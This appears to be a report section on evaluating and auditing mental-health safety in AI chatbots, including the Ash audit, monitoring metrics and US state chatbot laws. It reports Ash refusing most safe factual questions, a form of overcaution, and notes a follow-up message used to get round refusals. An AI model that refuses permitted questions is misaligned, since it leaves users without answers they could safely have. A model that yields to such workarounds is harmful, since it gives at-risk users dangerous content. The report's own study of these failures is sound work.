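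The developer should publish the share of conversations that pass on both help and safety, rather than an average of the two scores, which would let good planning make up for a dangerous reply. An assistant that passes 90% on each might pass both in 80% to 90% of conversations, depending on how often its failures coincide. An assistant that refused everything would score zero, and one that always did the task would fail every case with explicit danger. With 40 tasks, three versions of each and five runs, the test would take 600 conversations, fewer than one comparison of two versions requires.

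None of the three benchmarks tests whether an assistant can both help with an everyday task and respond safely when a user discloses suicidal thoughts in the same conversation. VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, SIM-VAIL scores risks, and K-Bench's seven areas don't include help with tasks. Anthropic publishes failures and over-refusals together, but it measures them on different messages, and a reply that isn't a refusal can still be of little use. Kuhlmeier's clinicians came closer by rating planning and safety in the same conversations, but no simulated user disclosed a suicidal thought.

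The combined test could also run over several days. On the second day, the simulated Daniel would say he hadn't opened the envelope and call himself useless, and the assistant would have to judge whether to make the step smaller, ask about his safety or do both.

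## Monitoring after release and meeting legal duties

Even a test that follows a simulated Daniel for several days covers only what its developers thought to include. Real users abbreviate, change the subject and invent their own words. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the mental health chatbot Ash who explained a private code for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and later used only the code. Ash's classifier missed it, but the chatbot recognized the code and gave crisis resources.

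Conversations also run longer than tests. K-Bench stopped after 20 turns, while someone sorting out their paperwork may keep one chat open for weeks. A company may also replace the model, edit the system prompt or raise the classifier's threshold, and any of these changes can make pre-release test results out of date.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues checked how Ash handled suicidal thoughts and self-harm in a random sample of conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company partly funded a fifth author's research.

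Ash has two layers of protection. Slingshot trained the model that writes the replies so that it gives a crisis line when it recognises a risk. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis resources. The researchers looked for conversations where both layers failed.

An automated judge read each conversation four times. In the September 2025 batch, a conversation needed only one flag to qualify for review. The researchers removed the conversations that the classifier had already caught, and two psychologists reviewed the rest, with a third to settle disagreements. The psychologists could not keep up with the volume, so in the December batch a conversation needed at least three flags.

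| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved non-suicidal self-injury. One user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the chat. Another agreed to contact a person, but Ash gave no number. In the third conversation, Ash calmed the user without mentioning any resources, and the user left feedback that the urge had passed. The last two conversations may have been reasonable. The audit recorded whether crisis resources appeared, which is weak evidence of the quality of the rest of the reply.

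The paper gives the failure rate as 3 in 800, or 0.38%. But those 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. Without them, the rate is at least 3 in 536, or 0.56%. The classifier alone missed at least 80 of the 536, about 15%, and the model made up for 77 of those misses. A developer who relies on a classifier and a banner should expect similar misses.

The judge could also have missed conversations. To check, clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing which ones the judge had flagged. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. From no failures in 600, the researchers estimated that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But the failure rate matters most among the roughly 1% of conversations that involved any risk, and six successes out of six are compatible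 with a true failure rate of up to 39%. To bring that limit below 5%, clinicians would need about 60 confirmed cases without a failure, so they would have to read about 6,000 random conversations.

### How the audit compares with the tests

The researchers also gave Ash and six general-purpose models 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 100 times each. The prompts came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. An automated judge rated 6.2% of Ash's replies harmful. The paper's abstract gives a range of 18% to 52% for the other models, but its table puts the lowest, DeepSeek V3, at 17.2%. On the self-harm prompts alone, 0.4% of Ash's replies were rated harmful, rising to 10% after a follow-up message meant to get round a refusal.

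These tests used bare models, so they don't show how ChatGPT would have replied. OpenAI has since released newer models. On two other sets of test prompts, every model scored close to 100%, so those sets are no longer useful for telling good models apart.

The 6.2% and the 0.38% measure different failures. Most of the prompts were designed to get harmful content out of the model, whereas the audit looked for cases where people revealed a risk and received no crisis resources. A company needs both figures because a chatbot could show a helpline in every risky conversation and still give dangerous dieting advice.

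Ash's caution also had a drawback. It directly answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated safest, such as how many people die by suicide each year, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. The audit didn't count needless refusals, so it can't show how many real users went without an answer they could safely have had.

### What to count

A company that monitors its own assistant needs at least five measures:

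| Measure | How to get it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Missed risks | Clinicians read a random sample of conversations that nothing flagged | Reading only flagged conversations |
| False flags | Clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations | Treating every denial by a user as proof of a false flag |
| Over-refusals | Reviewers mark safe requests that got no useful answer | Counting only outright refusals |
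| Time to human review | Measure from the user's message to the reviewer's decision | Starting the clock when a reviewer opens the case |
| Changes between versions | Give the old and new versions to random groups of users in the same weeks | Changing the judge or its threshold at the same time |

The number of flagged Ash conversations fell 61% between the two batches, from 576 to 224, mostly because the second batch used a stricter threshold of at least three flags from the judge. In September, 258 conversations had met that threshold, so the drop under the same threshold was only 13%, which could be due to chance.

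Small counts can also make equally safe versions look different. Suppose reviewers read equal samples from two versions of Daniel's planning app and find three missed risks in the old version and eight in the new one. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time, so the company should read more conversations before concluding that the new version is worse. But a single reply with instructions for self-harm is reason enough to restore the old version, just as it would be to stop a release.

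Average review times also hide the slowest cases. If nine cases take 20 minutes each and the tenth takes 14 hours, the median is still 20 minutes. The company should report the slowest cases separately, along with the hour each one arrived, because delays at night are a staffing problem.

Reviewers should check that a crisis number works where the user lives. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 29 chatbots. Of these, 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those 23 at first gave numbers for another country. Reviewers who only counted helpline notices would have recorded all 18 as successes.

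All this requires people to read intimate conversations. The company can ask users for permission, remove names before review and limit who sees the text. But people who agree may differ from those who refuse, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge about their own sample, and users with the most to hide probably refuse more often.

### Who can check from outside

Slingshot keeps the Ash transcripts private because of what users disclosed in them. That is a good reason, but keeping them private prevents anyone else from repeating the review. A company could let independent clinicians read a random sample on its premises, under a confidentiality agreement that leaves them free to publish the results. Researchers can also ask users to donate their chats, and organisations such as Common Sense Media can test an app from their own accounts without the company's help.

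California has joined Connecticut and Virginia in recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These organisations will need an agreed standard, but Jonathan Cantor of RAND told Scienceline that researchers are still working out which chatbots to evaluate and how.

### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

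State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Most of the laws already in force either regulate companion chatbots or limit AI therapy. Either kind can apply to an assistant that only helps with tasks, depending on how its maker designs and advertises it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini probably don't qualify for this exemption, because they hold personal conversations as well as draft letters. Daniel's planning app is more likely to qualify, but would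 be less so if it remembered his worries and chatted about them.

An operator under this law must have a procedure to stop its chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish the details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures, without including personal information about users. The office will publish data from the reports. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify.

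A count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. With the classifier in the earlier example, the state would learn that there were 11,410 referrals per million users, but not that most were unnecessary or that the classifier had missed 75 people at risk. If the count doubled a year later, the cause could be more users, better detection or more false alarms. A company could make the report far more useful by voluntarily adding its rates of missed risks and false flags.

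California added stricter rules for children in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law, SB 1119, which legislators named after Adam Raine. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists the law's main duties. Operators must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. They must also tell a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or if they know the child has self-harmed. Independent auditors will send their findings to the state's attorney general, who will also oversee a system for reporting incidents. Families can sue over some violations.

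New York's AI companion law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It is narrower than California's. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered. The bill exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A planning app is therefore probably exempt, and the provider of a general-purpose assistant has a stronger argument than in California that the law doesn't cover it.

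Good task scaffolding comes close to that definition, though. An assistant that remembers Daniel's tax letter and asks him each morning how he feels already meets two of its three criteria. The safest course is to meet the law's duties anyway. The law requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, referral to crisis services, and reminders that the user is not talking to a human, given at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

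A second New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with users under 18, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Providers must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't need a government ID (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A court could order a company to pay damages, shut the chatbot down or destroy data.

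### State limits on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, including therapy through AI. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. Other states have copied this model or chosen a milder one. The table draws on Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), a survey for the app maker Veisund; Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026); and the law firms DLA Piper (2025) and Hooper Lundy (2026). The last column is an interpretation of the rules, and courts may read them differently.

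| State | Main rule | Does it cover a general-purpose assistant used for tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont | AI may not provide therapy in place of a licensed professional | Probably not, unless the company offers it as therapy |
| Nevada | A company may not claim that its AI can provide mental health care, or offer AI programmed to do so | Probably not, without such claims or programming |
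| Tennessee | Nobody may advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | Only if the company advertises it that way |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their makers may not sell what users write | No |
| Nebraska | Any conversational AI service must disclose that it is AI and may not present itself as designed for professional mental health care | Yes |

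Moen gives the effective date of Rhode Island's law as 22 June 2026, but Becker's Behavioral Health gives 1 January 2027, so a company should already comply in case the earlier date is correct.

Illinois law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Helping Daniel open a letter doesn't obviously qualify, but the method comes from behavioural activation, so an app that used the same software and called it a treatment for depression could be illegal there. The law exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, but doesn't specify whether a chatbot can count as self-help material. Lopopolo (2026) notes in *U.S. states are all over the map* that the same product can be legal in one state and expose its maker to criminal charges in another.

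California's legislature also passed a ban, SB 903, by 40 votes to none in the Senate and 74 to one in the Assembly, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

### Federal agencies and other countries

No federal statute covered AI therapy or mental health chatbots in late October 2026, according to Moen. The GUARD Act, a bill senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors.

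The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A general-purpose assistant that drafts letters normally falls outside these rules, even if the user has depression, but the rules would apply if a company marketed the same assistant as a treatment for depression. An FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, and the agency had not authorised any such devices by then.

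The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act on false safety claims about any assistant. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. The orders were for a study and don't mean that any of the companies broke the law.

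The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose assistants. It prohibits AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm, and requires companies to tell users they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. An app marketed as a treatment for depression may also need approval as a medical device.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services that let users share content with each other or search the web, so it can apply to an assistant that searches websites but may not apply to a closed one-to-one chatbot. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. General-purpose assistants may have duties under the codes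 too, depending on how likely they are to produce such material.

### Banning AI therapy while general-purpose assistants stay available

Supporters of a ban on therapy claims by chatbots point to the protections that licensing gives patients. A licensed therapist has training and a duty of confidentiality, and can lose the licence for harming a patient. A chatbot that calls itself a therapist gains the trust people place in the profession but offers none of these protections, and its users may put off seeing a doctor. Supporters argue that a ban would prevent this misleading claim but still let people ask ChatGPT for help with a letter.

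The main objection to the ban is that people who can't find a therapist will use whatever is still available. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office in favour of the ban. If the law removes chatbots built for mental health, these people will still have general-purpose assistants, which no one has adequately validated for that use. Companies would also have a reason to relabel their products as "wellness" apps and to avoid trials that make them look like treatment.

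Illinois's ban also covers supervised use. Licensed professionals there may not let AI interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication, so a psychologist couldn't offer patients a chatbot like Therabot between sessions, even if staff monitored every conversation as they did in the Dartmouth trial. This is hard to justify on safety grounds when those patients can discuss the same problems with ChatGPT without anyone monitoring the conversation.

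However, the evidence for purpose-built chatbots is too weak to be certain that a ban would harm patients. ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT in the small trial that compared them, and Limbic's app did no better than a workbook. A state might reasonably ask for better results before allowing companies to sell chatbot therapy.

In *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Medical Association and California Hospital Association praised AI's potential in health care but opposed California's bill unless legislators amended it. Emily Haroz, deputy director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention, told Scienceline that AI shouldn't be banned from mental health care but needs safeguards and monitoring over time.

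Utah's approach comes closer to that. It permits mental health chatbots, restricts what companies do with users' data, and gives companies that file a safety policy a possible defence in court. A state could add a ban on unproven claims of treatment, while allowing trials and supervised use by clinicians. It could also apply the same crisis duties to every assistant that holds personal conversations, because someone who is suicidal needs a safe answer whether the app is marketed as a therapist or a planner.
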